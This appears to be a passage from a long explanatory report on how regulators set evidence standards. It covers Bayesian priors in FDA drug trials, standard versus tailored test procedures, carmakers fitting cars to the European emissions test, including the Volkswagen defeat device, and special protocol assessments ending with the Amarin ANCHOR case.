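- **From benefits and harms.** The regulator can raise a until the benefit outweighs the side effects, or choose c to minimise the expected damage from wrong decisions. A c of 0.975 makes sense on this basis if a false approval does 39 times as much harm as a correct approval does good.

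The error-rate method is the most controversial. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, reports the statistician Frank Harrell's objection that decision-makers need the probability that the drug under review works, and that tying a Bayesian rule to long-run error rates only confuses matters. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, calls it discouraging that the FDA lists this method first. But the FDA recommends it mainly for trials with complicated adaptive designs or with priors that contain no outside information. It allows the other methods when a company wants to count earlier data.

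### Borrowing from earlier trials

The FDA's main example of counting earlier data is REBYOTA, a treatment made from donated stool that prevents repeat infections with the gut bacterium *C. difficile*. The primary analysis of the company's Phase 3 trial used a Bayesian model that borrowed data from an earlier Phase 2 trial. The FDA approved the product in 2022. Borrowing suited this case because both trials tested the same product against a placebo. It is riskier when the earlier data come from different patients or from a study without a comparison group.

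Companies have most often proposed borrowing for children and for rare diseases, where large trials are hard to run. Suppose a drug lowered adults' blood pressure by 4 points more than a placebo did, with a standard error of 1 point, and the company runs an equally precise trial in children. The table shows the probability that the drug works in children for each of four ways of handling the adult data. The last column uses a prior that puts half its weight on the adult result and half on a distribution that allows almost any effect.

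| Result in children, compared with placebo | Adult data ignored | Adult data at full weight | Adult data at quarter weight | Half-and-half prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point worse | 16% | 98% | 50% | 17% |
| No difference | 50% | 99.8% | 81% | 56% |
| 1 point better | 84% | Over 99.9% | 96% | 91% |
| 2 points better | 97.7% | Over 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.4% |
| **Chance that a drug with no effect in children passes at c = 0.975** | 2.5% | 89% | 12% | 6% |

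If adult data counted at full weight, the regulator would approve the drug even if children did slightly worse on it than on the placebo. The FDA warns that adult data can outweigh the results of the trial in children in this way, so it expects companies to discount borrowed data when they are unsure how far it applies. Quarter weight is a fixed discount, under which four adults count as much as one child.

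With the half-and-half prior, the analysis relies heavily on the adult data when the children's result is close to the adult one. It mostly ignores the adult data when the two results disagree, which statisticians call prior-data conflict. The FDA asks companies to simulate such conflicts before the trial, including the case in which the drug has no effect in the new patients.

The last row of the table is an ordinary false positive rate. The FDA advises against using it to measure how much prior information a company has borrowed, mainly because it makes little sense to assume that the drug does nothing while using a prior based on evidence that it works. In this example, raising c until a useless drug passed only 2.5% of the time would cancel the adult data altogether, and the children's trial would have to succeed on its own.

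That reasoning is sound if the regulator trusts the prior. When the applicant supplied it, the false positive rate still matters because it gives the chance that the drug passes if the applicant is wrong and the drug is useless. It also affects whether an applicant can expect to profit from testing a drug it believes is useless. If the trial costs $50 million, raising a useless drug's chance of passing from 2.5% to 12% cuts the break-even value of approval from $2 billion to about $430 million.

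### Testing the rule against other priors

The FDA calls the prior used in the final calculation the analysis prior. To see how well a planned trial would perform, the company also simulates it under other assumptions about the drug, called design priors. Suppose the company uses the quarter-weight rule and the drug, if it works in children, lowers their blood pressure by 3 points. If there is an 80% chance that the drug works, 3% of approvals under this rule would be false, compared with 22% if the chance is 30%.

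The analysis prior is identical in both cases, so the company's final report would give the same probability of effectiveness for the same trial result. Only the design priors show how much the rule depends on optimism. The FDA recommends including pessimistic design priors but doesn't say how pessimistic they should be, or how many false approvals under them would be too many.

A regulator can also build the pessimism into the analysis by using a sceptical prior, which assumes that large effects are unlikely, so a drug needs stronger data to pass. Suppose the prior centres on no effect and carries as much weight as the trial. The trial then has to show an improvement of 2.8 points instead of 2, and a useless drug passes 0.3% of the time instead of 2.5%. The FDA suggests that such priors could suit a drug when similar drugs have repeatedly failed, but notes that they haven't been standard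 practice. Applicants have little reason to propose one, so these priors will probably stay rare unless the agency asks for them.

### Setting the level from the burden of disease

The prior determines how often approvals are wrong, but the regulator also has to decide how much each kind of mistake matters. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculates significance levels by weighting each kind of mistake by its effect on patients. An earlier version with the same title (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) gives the details of the method.

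They measure the severity of a disease on a scale from 0 to 1:

severity = (deaths + years lived with disability) ÷ (deaths + people with the disease)

In Montazerhodjat and Lo's model, the harm to each patient from rejecting an effective drug equals the severity of the disease. The harm from approving an ineffective drug is 0.07, which is the severity, on the same scale, of the side effects of medical treatment in general. The model also counts harm during the trial, since some patients take an ineffective drug and a longer trial delays an effective one. They choose the significance level and trial size that minimise total expected harm, assuming that half of all drugs work.

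The table shows some of their results. The break-even probability is the posterior probability above which approval does more good than harm. The two costs determine its value.

| Disease | Severity | Break-even probability that the drug works | Best significance level | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 9% | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis | 0.49 | 13% | 16.6% | 1,300 |
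| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 28% | 5.1% | 1,845 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 58% | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The 2019 version gives ranges of 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer. By these figures, the usual 2.5% threshold is far too strict for the deadliest diseases and somewhat too lax for milder ones.

The general point is convincing, since a dying patient with no other treatment has less to lose from a useless drug. The specific levels are much less certain. The 27.9% level for pancreatic cancer assumes an even chance that the drug works, which is optimistic. If the prior were 10% and the trial stayed the same size, the best level would fall to about 9%. The model also sets the loss from rejecting an effective drug equal to the entire burden of the disease, although it assumes that the drug has only a small effect. If the drug removed a tenth of the burden, and the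 loss were set to match, the best level would be about 8%. With both changes it would be about 1.5%, which is stricter than current practice.

Bates and colleagues criticise this proposal for ignoring how a looser level changes who applies. At a level of 27.9%, a company could profit on average from a $50 million trial of a useless drug if approval were worth more than about $180 million. If such companies pushed the prior from 50% to 10%, the share of approvals that go to useless drugs would rise from 22% to 72%. On Montazerhodjat and Lo's own weights, approving these drugs would still do pancreatic cancer patients more good than harm, because 28% of the drugs would work and the break-even probability is 9%. But those weights leave out the price of the drugs and assume that a useless drug doesn't keep patients from trying a better one.

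Applicants would also change their trials. In the model, the regulator chooses the number of patients, but in practice the company usually does. At a level of 27.9%, a company with an effective drug could test a quarter as many patients as the model recommends and still have an 80% chance of passing. A regulator that adopted the looser level would also need to set a minimum trial size.

### When the applicant proposes the prior

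Any standard that depends on the prior gives the applicant a reason to exaggerate it. The earlier trial cost $10 million to set up and $40 million for its patients. If the regulator wanted no more than 3% of approvals to be false, a company would save about $36 million on patients by persuading the regulator that the prior was 50% instead of 5%.

A company can argue for a favourable prior without hiding or inventing anything. Suppose it has run four early trials of a useless drug, each a quarter the size of the pivotal trial, and borrows one of them at full weight. The drug passes 2.5% of the time overall if the company commits to one trial before any results are in, but about 5.7% of the time if it waits and borrows the best of the four. The regulator may know about all four trials, but the company can usually find a reason why the other three are less relevant, such as a different dose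 or sicker patients.

The same bias arises even with only one early trial. Companies tend to continue with drugs that did well in Phase 2, and some of those drugs did well by luck. A prior based only on the Phase 2 result would count that luck as evidence that the drug works, so the prior also has to reflect how often drugs with similar early results later fail.

*Considering some anti Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026), another post on Gelman's blog, welcomes the FDA's description of the prior as information from before the study instead of as a subjective belief. This helps when the applicant has a stake in the result, because a regulator can check data and ask what is missing, which it can't do with a belief. The description doesn't settle how relevant the data are, and that is what the applicant and regulator have the most room to bargain over.

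#### Fixing the prior in advance

The FDA wants companies to specify and justify the prior in the trial's protocol. FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), a short summary of the draft, recommends submitting the details before the trial starts to leave time for discussion. If the prior could be chosen after the trial, a company whose drug lowered children's blood pressure by 1.3 points could fail the ordinary test and then find that giving the adult data quarter weight was just enough to pass.

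A company that fixes its prior before the new trial can still choose among old trials whose results it already knows. The FDA suggests that it can help to settle the borrowing method before anyone has seen the results of the trials to be borrowed. That is possible when a company plans its Phase 2 and Phase 3 trials together, but not when it borrows from adult trials that finished years ago. For older data, the FDA asks the company to write rules for which studies to include before it starts searching for them, and to explain why it left out any source.

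#### A prior chosen by the regulator

The regulator could instead supply the prior, for example from the success rates of past drugs for the same disease at the same stage. The applicant couldn't inflate this number, and a regulator that has reviewed many companies' failures can estimate it better than a single company. Publishing it beforehand would also let companies plan their trials around it.

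The drawback is that an average ignores what is special about the drug. A company with an unusually good candidate would have to run the same large trial as everyone else, and might decide not to. The average would also go out of date if the standard changed, because a looser standard attracts weaker drugs. The FDA's draft instead leaves the company to propose the prior and the agency to question it.

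#### Discounting

Discounting borrowed data limits the damage if they turn out to be misleading, and the half-and-half prior does this better than a fixed discount in the blood-pressure example. But someone has to choose how much to discount, and an applicant that wanted to borrow more could argue for a 90% weight on the adult data instead of 50%. The FDA acknowledges that choosing the weight is the main difficulty with this method.

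Slides from the *American Course on Drug Development* list two other remedies for a prior with too much influence: a stricter success criterion and a larger pivotal trial. Enlarging the trial would take many more children to work on its own. Even with four times as many, a drug with no effect in children would still pass 42% of the time if the adult data kept full weight.

#### Sensitivity tests

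A sensitivity test repeats the analysis with different priors to see whether the conclusion changes. It takes almost no extra work and shows how much the result depends on the applicant's choice of prior. An improvement of 3 points in children would pass even if the analysis ignored the adult data or used the sceptical prior described earlier, so nobody would need to argue about the prior. An improvement of 1 point would pass only if the analysis borrowed heavily from the adult data.

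The FDA does not require any particular result from these sensitivity tests. If a drug passes under the company's prior but fails under a reasonable alternative, the company and the regulator have to negotiate after the trial, when the company has spent its money and patients may be asking for the drug. The regulator can avoid this by naming one or two less favourable priors before the trial and requiring the drug to pass under those as well. Companies then gain less from exaggerating, because a more optimistic prior doesn't help once the less favourable ones decide the outcome.

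### The case for a uniform level

Even with these safeguards, a regulator may reasonably prefer one significance level for all products. If the level is fixed at 0.025, a company can calculate years before its trial how many patients it needs. If the level depends on a prior the agency hasn't yet accepted, the company can't complete that calculation, and it may run a weaker trial or none.

A uniform level also treats applicants equally. Under a standard that depends on the prior, two companies could submit equally good pivotal trials for the same disease and get different decisions because one had paid for more early research or had better statisticians to argue its case. Small companies would probably be at a disadvantage in both. Some of the difference in decisions is justified, since early research provides real evidence, but the regulator would have trouble separating that evidence from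 skilled advocacy.

Bargaining also takes up reviewers' time and can make decisions inconsistent. Bates and colleagues cite Janiaud and others (2021), whose study of borderline FDA decisions suggested that the agency had no consistent standard for substantial evidence when it applied flexible criteria. Reviewers can point to a fixed number when a company or its supporters press for an exception.

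A uniform threshold doesn't keep the prior out of the decision. Reviewers still use it when they ask for a second trial, judge whether confirmatory evidence is strong, or doubt a surprising result, as the FDA did with vesnarinone. Ji adds that companies already rely on earlier evidence when they calculate the size of an ordinary trial. Bayesian analysis makes these assumptions explicit, so others can challenge them.

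A few published significance levels would keep much of the predictability. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs with a 50% prior chance of working and 1,000 with a 5% chance, in trials with 80% power at a significance level of 0.025. In the low-prior group, the regulator would approve about 24 useless drugs and 40 effective ones. If it used 0.005 for that group and trials stayed the same size, it would approve about 19 fewer useless drugs and 10 fewer effective ones. Lowering the level further to 0.0013 would reject only three or four more useless drugs and another nine effective ones.

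With two levels, the regulator only has to decide which group a drug belongs to, and it can base that decision on facts that are hard to inflate, such as whether any drug that works the same way has already succeeded. Companies would still argue about drugs near the boundary, but the argument would be over one question before the trial, which is easier to contain than a negotiation over every number in the prior.

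## Standard test procedures or protocols tailored to the product

A regulator can also reduce bargaining by writing the test procedure itself, as regulators largely do for chemical safety and car emissions. The firm still runs and pays for the test, but it follows the same method as every other firm. For drugs, however, the FDA mostly specifies what a trial's design has to achieve, and the company writes a protocol for its own drug.

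### A standard test for toxic chemicals

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, publishes standard methods for testing chemicals. Its guideline 408, *Repeated Dose 90-day Oral Toxicity Study in Rodents* (2018), is a test for harm from repeated exposure. A company feeds a chemical to rats every day for 90 days, then kills them and examines their organs. The table shows what the guideline fixes and what it leaves open.

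| Feature | What the guideline fixes | What the company chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | Healthy young rodents, preferably rats, under nine weeks old at the first dose | The strain, or another rodent if it can justify one |
| Groups | At least ten males and ten females per dose, with random assignment | Whether to add animals, for example to see if they recover |
| Doses | At least three dose levels and a control group | The size of each dose, and whether to give it in food, in water or by stomach tube |
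| Measurements | Weekly weighing, blood and hormone tests, and samples of more than 30 tissues | Some further hormone and sperm tests |
| Report | Results for every animal, and the reasons for the doses | The statistical methods, which it should select when it designs the study |

Groups of 20 can easily miss a harm that affects one member in 20, as in the injection example. To compensate, the guideline says the top dose should be high enough to cause toxicity without killing the animals or making them suffer severely, so a company can't get a clean result just by using tiny doses. The company may skip the full study if a dose of at least 1,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day (70 grams a day for a 70-kilogram person) does no harm and similar chemicals give no reason for concern.

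A shared method also lets countries share results. Under the OECD's Mutual Acceptance of Data system, regulators in participating countries accept each other's safety tests if the laboratory followed the guidelines and the OECD's rules on laboratory practice. Testing one new pesticide ingredient costs about €21.5 million, according to the OECD, so repeating the tests for each country would be very expensive.

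OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019) estimates that its work on chemicals saves governments and industry more than €309 million a year. *OECD Mutual Acceptance of Data for Chemicals*, from the Pacific economic forum APEC, breaks this down into €318 million of savings and €9 million of costs, and adds that companies need 32,702 fewer animals a year to test new industrial chemicals. The total is the OECD's own estimate, based partly on surveys of governments and companies that benefit. It also includes savings from common report formats and from computer predictions that replace some tests. Drug companies, however, have no comparable guarantee.

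### Required data without a required method

US pesticide rules combine the two systems. eCFR's *Data Requirements for Pesticides* (2007), known as part 158, lists the data that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) needs for each of 12 patterns of use, such as food crops grown in greenhouses. Some studies are always required, while others depend on the product's properties, the likely exposure or earlier results. For example, a company starts with short laboratory tests on birds and fish, and may have to run field studies if the results suggest a problem.

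The EPA publishes its recommended test methods separately from Part 158, and a company may use any other appropriate method that serves the same purpose. It can use OECD methods, but the EPA warns that some are less strict than its own about test length and choice of species.

The EPA also promises not to reject a study merely because the agency began recommending a different protocol after the study started. But it can still demand more data if the standard list isn't enough to judge a product's risks, so a company can estimate the minimum cost of testing but not the maximum.

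### How carmakers fitted cars to the European test

Knowing guideline 408 in advance doesn't help a chemical company much, because it would be hard to design a chemical that harms people but leaves no trace in a rat's organs. Carmakers could do far more to prepare for their test.

Until 2017, the European Union approved new cars using the New European Driving Cycle, a fixed pattern of speeds that a car follows on rollers in a laboratory. The procedure dates from the 1980s, and the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT, 2016) points out that it was not originally meant to measure fuel consumption. The same test also determined a car's official carbon dioxide (CO₂) figure, because CO₂ emissions are proportional to the fuel a car burns. That figure became much more important in 2009, when the EU set compulsory CO₂ targets with penalties.

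*From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019) compared official figures with the fuel use of about 1.3 million cars, taken from drivers' records, company fleets and road tests. In 2001, new cars emitted about 8% more CO₂ on the road than in the official test. By 2017 the gap was 39%. Official emissions fell by 30% over that period, from 170 to 119 grams per kilometre, but emissions on the road fell by only about 10%. The gap cost the average buyer of a new car around €400 a year in unexpected fuel bills.

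Much of this was legal. Mock and German (2015), in *The future of vehicle emissions testing and compliance*, describe several choices that the rules left to carmakers:

- A company could declare a CO₂ figure about 4% lower than the one it measured. A car that emitted 100 grams per kilometre in the test could officially emit 96.
- The company measured the car's air and rolling resistance by letting it coast on a track, and the laboratory set its rollers to match. The results weren't public, and no authority repeated the measurement.
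- The company could choose which EU country approved the car. The British authority's marketing promised to "help you to get your products to market quickly".

Mock and German cite a Dutch study of eight cars in which newer models had official CO₂ emissions about 11% lower than similar older ones just because their makers had exploited the coasting test more fully.

Carmakers also changed the cars, adding stop-start systems that switch the engine off when the car is standing still. The old cycle had much more idling than normal driving, so these systems saved more fuel in the laboratory than on the road. The share of new European cars with stop-start rose from under 5% in 2007 to more than a third by 2015. In the United States, where the test had less idling, only 6% of 2014 cars had it. Stop-start does save some fuel, but the test exaggerated its value compared with improvements that would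 have saved more in ordinary traffic.

Researchers disagree about how much of the gap each cause explains. Tietge and colleagues cite estimates that the resistance figures account for more than a third and the leeway in the laboratory test for more than half. *Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions from passenger cars in Europe*, a review from the European Commission's research centre, gives that leeway a smaller role and adds that wind, rain and hills may matter more than previously assumed. But weather and hills can't explain why the gap more than quadrupled. The gap also tended to jump when a carmaker redesigned a model, which points to the cars and their tests rather than to drivers.

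### What the Volkswagen case revealed

In 2015, Volkswagen was found to have gone beyond these loopholes by installing an illegal "defeat device" in some diesel cars, software that ran the pollution controls properly only when it recognised the laboratory test. The device hid emissions of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, so it doesn't explain the gap in CO₂.

Volkswagen was an extreme case of a wider problem. Mock and German report that modern diesel cars in Europe emitted on average about seven times as much nitrogen oxide on the road as in the official test. One system for controlling these gases raises fuel use by 1–2%, and another needs refills of a urea solution. Drivers notice the extra fuel and refills but not the extra pollution, so carmakers had a reason to use the controls as little as they could.

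The case also showed that a car that can recognise a laboratory test will pass again when the regulator repeats it. The United States already checked cars much more thoroughly than Europe did. The EPA retested about 15% of vehicles itself, and carmakers ran about 2,000 tests a year on cars already in use. Researchers exposed the discrepancy by instead measuring exhaust on the road.

### What the new cycle and road tests changed

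In September 2017, the EU began replacing the old procedure with the Worldwide Harmonized Light Vehicles Test Procedure. UC Davis' *Metrics & measurement methods* explains that the new test has more realistic driving and tighter rules on tyre pressure, vehicle weight and temperature. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) used German drivers' records for cars registered in 2018 and found a gap of 30% for the old test and about 8% for the new one.

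Limiting carmakers' choices may have mattered more than making the test's driving pattern more realistic. Transport & Environment, a campaign group, had three cars independently tested under both procedures, and the results differed by only 2% on average, while the carmakers' own declared figures differed by 19%. Three cars are too few to settle the question.

The gap has since started to grow again. All new cars registered in the EU since 2021 must have a meter that records fuel use, and Díaz and colleagues analysed data from about 8 million of them. For ordinary petrol and diesel cars, including hybrids that don't plug in, the gap rose from 18% in 2021 to 19% in 2023. Plug-in hybrids registered in 2023 emitted about five times their official figure, mainly because the procedure assumes owners drive on electricity far more than they do. Between 2018 and 2023, the official emissions of new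 cars with an engine fell by 16%, while their estimated on-road emissions fell by 1%.

Changing a test can be politically difficult even when it is widely known to be out of date. The EU changed the formula for plug-in hybrids in 2025 and plans another correction in 2027, but electrive's *ICCT study finds high CO₂ emissions from modern plug-in hybrids* (2026) reports that a preliminary draft in the European Parliament would suspend future corrections.

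For nitrogen oxides and some other pollutants, the EU added a test on public roads using portable equipment, and most new cars have had to pass it since 2019. Because traffic and hills vary, carmakers can't tune a car to one exact pattern of speeds. But the same car can give different results on the same route, for example because a traffic light was red the second time, so the regulator has to allow a wider margin for error or pay for more tests.

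### Why each system fails

A standard procedure makes products easier to compare, spares the regulator from negotiating each design and lets the firm plan its costs. But once firms know exactly what the test measures, a product designed for the test can outscore a better one, which makes the comparisons less reliable. Díaz and colleagues found that cars' CO2 emissions on the road exceeded their official figures by an average of 9% for Toyota and 26% for Renault and Fiat, excluding plug-in hybrids. At those averages, a Toyota and a Renault with the same official figure of 120 grams per kilometre would emit about 131 and 151 grams on the road. Some of the difference may come from who buys each make and how they drive.

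Standard procedures also go out of date. *Repeated Dose 90-day Oral Toxicity Study in Rodents* (2025) is the current version of guideline 408, which the OECD adopted in 1981. The OECD didn't add compulsory thyroid hormone tests to it until 2018, so a chemical tested under an earlier version may never have had its effects on those hormones measured.

A protocol written for one product avoids some of the problems of a standard procedure. No single procedure could properly test both an antidepressant and a vaccine, and a company with a new kind of product can propose a way to measure what it does. But the applicant can also choose conditions in which its product does well. Suppose a heart monitor misses 2% of irregular heartbeats when patients lie still and 10% when they walk, and the regulator allows up to 5%. The maker can propose a trial only in patients who are lying still, and the monitor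 would pass despite missing too many irregular heartbeats when patients walk.

To prevent this, the regulator has to understand the product well enough to ask about walking. With a standard procedure, it has to think of walking only once, and every later monitor gets the same test. But if it overlooks walking, every maker benefits from the mistake.

### Combining the two

#### A standard core with extra tests

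The regulator can require the same basic tests of every applicant and add others for particular products. Part 158 and the FDA's 2020 draft on diabetes drugs both do this. The basic tests let the regulator compare products, and the added ones cover risks that the basic tests miss.

The regulator should decide beforehand which results or product features trigger an extra test. In the heart monitor example, it could require a trial with walking patients for any device that people wear outside hospital. If an extra test instead depends on someone raising a concern, the applicant has a reason not to look for problems.

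#### Conditions drawn at random

Another option is to publish a list of possible test conditions and draw some at random after the firm submits its product. Suppose there are ten combinations of speed, temperature and load, and a car must pass in every condition drawn. The table shows the chance that it passes.

| Conditions in which the car meets the limit | Test always uses one known condition | One condition drawn at random | Three conditions drawn at random |
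|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| 5 of 10 | 100% | 50% | 8% |
| 8 of 10 | 100% | 80% | 47% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first column of results assumes that the maker has prepared the car for the known condition. With three random draws, even a car that meets the limit in eight of the ten conditions fails more often than it passes, so the maker has a strong reason to fix the other two.

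Testing under several randomly drawn conditions also makes good products more likely to fail. If measurement error makes a clean car fail 2% of the time in each condition, it fails about 6% of the time when it has to pass three. The results are also harder to compare, because different cars face different conditions. The regulator can keep published figures comparable by basing them on a standard test and using random conditions only to check them.

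Keeping the conditions secret has a similar effect, but the secret may leak, and firms learn about the test each time they take it. A lottery still works when everyone knows the full list of conditions. But the list has to be broad enough, because a car could still pollute heavily in conditions that aren't on it.

#### Retests by the regulator

A retest deters a firm only if failing it is expensive. Suppose a carmaker would gain €10 million by understating a model's emissions, and the regulator retests 15% of models. If a retest always exposes the understatement, the carmaker is better off being honest when getting caught costs it more than €67 million. If a retest exposes it only half the time, that amount rises to €133 million.

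Mock and German report that under Europe's old system, Germany and Sweden each retested only about 15 cars a year, and a bad result had no legal consequences. According to the European Commission, national authorities must now check official CO₂ figures on cars already in use.

Evidence from the United States gives some support to retesting. ICCT (2017) compared the EU, the United States, China and Japan, and found that the gap between official and actual emissions grew fastest in the EU. But the four markets also had different test cycles, so retesting may not be the main reason. Retests are most useful when they change the test conditions, because repeating the original test catches false figures but not cars designed to pass that test.

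#### Corrections from everyday use

The European Commission has to assess whether, from 2030, it could also use road data from the fuel meters to adjust each carmaker's official emissions. Díaz and colleagues argue that a correction could start in 2027. Under their proposal, a carmaker whose gap between official and on-road emissions grew would face a lower CO₂ target in later years to make up for the extra emissions.

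Correcting each company's figure by its own gap keeps a company from gaining an advantage by understating its emissions. Suppose two carmakers both report 100 grams per kilometre, but their cars emit 110 and 130 on the road. Adding the average gap of 20% would give both a figure of 120, which is too high for the first company and too low for the second.

This works for CO₂ because lower emissions later can offset higher ones now, but a drug company can't make up for injuries that way. The approach also requires a measurement as simple as fuel use, whereas a patient's recovery or heart attack could have many causes.

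### When to use which

A regulator choosing between a standard procedure and tailored protocols can start by estimating how many similar products it will review. Suppose writing a standard procedure takes 20 person-years of staff time, checking each product against it takes 0.1, and reviewing a tailored protocol takes 0.5. The standard procedure saves staff time after 50 products. If the technology changes so quickly that the procedure needs rewriting after 30 products, tailored protocols take less staff time.

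The regulator should also ask how easily a firm could pass the test without improving the product. A published procedure is fairly safe when this is difficult, as with a rat study that examines dozens of tissues. If it is easy, as with a test that uses a fixed pattern of speeds, the regulator needs to randomize the conditions or check how the product performs in everyday use. If it can do neither, a standard procedure may be worse than no official figure, because buyers and tax authorities will rely on a number that firms have learned to manipulate.

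A tailored protocol makes more sense for a new kind of product, provided the regulator has staff who can spot test conditions chosen to favour the product. Once the regulator has reviewed several similar products, it can turn the best parts of their protocols into a standard core and negotiate only the rest.

Whoever writes a standard procedure also has to keep it up to date. An amendment on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, shows that the EU was still adding rules to reduce "testing flexibilities" in 2023. A regulator can plan for updates by scheduling reviews and deciding in advance what would trigger an earlier one, such as a gap of more than 10% between test results and performance in everyday use. It should also say how it will treat products already in testing, as the EPA does, so that firms don't delay their tests to wait for the new version.

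## Agreeing the protocol in advance through special protocol assessments

A drug company that writes its own protocol may learn after the trial that the regulator wanted a different one. In the United States, it can reduce that risk by requesting a special protocol assessment, which asks the FDA to agree to the design in writing before the trial starts. Congress created these assessments in 1997, in the same law that let the FDA approve drugs on one trial plus confirmatory evidence.

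### How the procedure works

The current rules are in FDA's guidance document *Special Protocol Assessment* (2018). The procedure is mainly for trials that will be the primary basis for a claim that a drug works. Most are Phase 3 trials, but a Phase 2 trial qualifies if the company will rely on it for accelerated approval. The procedure also covers certain animal studies, tests of a drug's shelf life, and trials comparing a copy of a biological drug with the original. Medical devices don't qualify, and neither do trials that have begun screening or enrolling patients.

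The procedure has four steps:

1. The company meets the FDA, usually at the end of Phase 2, to discuss the trial and what it is meant to prove.
2. It submits one complete protocol, including the planned statistical analysis, with specific questions for the agency. It has to justify the dose, the control group, the outcome and the length of treatment. If most patients will come from abroad, it should explain why the results would apply to Americans.
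3. The FDA reviews the protocol. It aims to answer 90% of requests within 45 days, but can take longer if it needs outside advice. A company that revises its protocol unprompted during the review starts a new 45-day period.
4. The FDA sends a letter that records an agreement or explains why there isn't one. Without an agreement, the company can revise the protocol, ask for a meeting or run the trial anyway.

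An agreement covers the features that decide whether the trial could support approval, such as the outcome and the analysis, but not every detail of the protocol. Under the U.S. Code, it can change after testing begins only if the company consents in writing or the director of the FDA division reviewing the drug decides that a "substantial scientific issue" has been identified since testing began and is essential to judging whether the drug is safe and works.

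The FDA can withdraw from an agreement if a serious new issue arises. Its examples include new data that cast doubt on the agreed outcome, a safety problem with similar drugs, and a major change in how doctors diagnose or treat the disease. The agency can also withdraw if the company gave it false or incomplete information. If the company changes the outcome or the type of patient without permission, the agreement no longer binds the FDA.

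Even an agreement that stays in force doesn't guarantee approval. The FDA may still decide that the drug's side effects outweigh its benefit, or that the company ran the trial badly. The agreement also doesn't mean that one trial will be enough. The company has to raise that question separately at the earlier meeting.

### What each side gains

An agreement helps protect the company from the FDA raising its standard after the company has paid for the trial. Suppose a trial costs $50 million and has a 40% chance of success, and approval is worth $200 million. If success always led to approval, the company would expect to gain $30 million. If it thinks there is a 40% chance that the FDA will reject the outcome measure after a successful trial, it expects to lose $2 million and doesn't run the trial. An agreement that cut this risk to 5% would raise the expected gain to $26 million.

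Agreeing the protocol in advance protects the regulator against analyses that the company chooses after seeing the data. *Optimal Pre-Analysis Plans* (Kasy and Spiess, 2022) models a company that has several possible results and reports only some of them. The company can't falsify a result, but the regulator can't tell whether a missing result is hidden or never existed.

In their main example, the evidence could come from two sites. The first produces a usable result 90% of the time and the second 50% of the time, and the company knows beforehand which sites will produce one. The table shows four of their approval rules at a significance level of 0.025, for a drug whose test would have 80% power with both sites and 51% with one.

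| Rule | Useless drug passes | Effective drug passes |
|---|---|---|
| Accept whichever results the company reports | 3.9% | 63% |
| Require results from both sites | 1.1% | 36% |
| Judge every drug on the first site alone | 2.3% | 46% |
| Let the company name its sites beforehand, and require all of them | 2.4% | 61% |

When the company can choose what to report, it can present results from the first site, the second or both combined, which gives a useless drug extra chances to pass. The chance that it passes grows quickly with the number of results to choose from. Kasy and Spiess find that with ten possible results and a nominal significance level of 5%, a useless treatment passes almost half the time.

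Requiring results from both sites stops this, but it rejects many good drugs because the second site often produces none. A plan agreed in advance avoids most of that loss because the company can use what it knows about its sites when writing it. Kasy and Spiess prove that the regulator's best rule has this form in general. The company chooses any test that keeps to the significance level, and the regulator then assumes the worst about any result the test requires but the company leaves out.

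A regulator that sees all the data can run every analysis itself, so hidden results are less of a problem. But the regulator still has to decide which analysis counts, and the company often knows more about which outcome or group of patients will show the drug's effect. The company's advice is more useful before the trial, when its best strategy is to recommend the analysis most likely to detect a real effect. Once the results are in, it would recommend whichever analysis came out best.

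### Amarin and the ANCHOR trial

The best-known broken agreement concerned Vascepa, a purified omega-3 fatty acid made from fish oil by the company Amarin. In July 2012, the FDA approved it for people with very high levels of triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, mainly to prevent inflammation of the pancreas. Amarin also wanted to sell it to people taking statins to lower their cholesterol who still had fairly high triglycerides (200 to 499 milligrams per decilitre). The reason to treat these people was to prevent heart attacks and strokes.

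Counting heart attacks takes years, so Amarin proposed a 12-week trial, ANCHOR, that would measure triglycerides instead. The FDA agreed to the protocol in July 2009. It also wanted a longer trial to test whether Vascepa prevented heart attacks, strokes and similar events, and Amarin had to enrol at least half of that trial's patients before applying for approval. Amarin said this condition cost it more than $100 million and delayed its application by over 16 months. The FDA agreed to the protocol for the longer trial, REDUCE-IT, in August 2011.

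In ANCHOR, triglycerides fell 21.5% more on Vascepa than on a mineral-oil placebo, and the trial met every numerical goal in the agreement. Amarin applied for approval in February 2013.

Meanwhile, other researchers had been testing whether lowering triglycerides prevents heart disease in people who already take statins. An FDA official who oversaw the reviewing division described three of these trials to a federal court in *Declaration of Curtis Rosebraugh* (2015):

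- **ACCORD-Lipid**, published in March 2010, added the drug fenofibrate to a statin and found no significant reduction in heart attacks, strokes and similar events.
- **AIM-HIGH**, published in December 2011, added niacin in 3,414 patients. The researchers stopped early because they saw no benefit.
- **HPS2-THRIVE**, presented in March 2013, added niacin and a second drug to reduce flushing. It had 25,673 patients and also found no benefit.

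All three treatments lowered triglycerides. On 16 October 2013, the FDA asked its outside advisers whether it should approve wider use of Vascepa before REDUCE-IT finished. They voted 9 to 2 against because the evidence didn't convincingly show that the drug reduced heart risk, according to Healio's *FDA panel does not favor expanded indications for Vascepa* (2013). Thirteen days later, the FDA rescinded the ANCHOR agreement.

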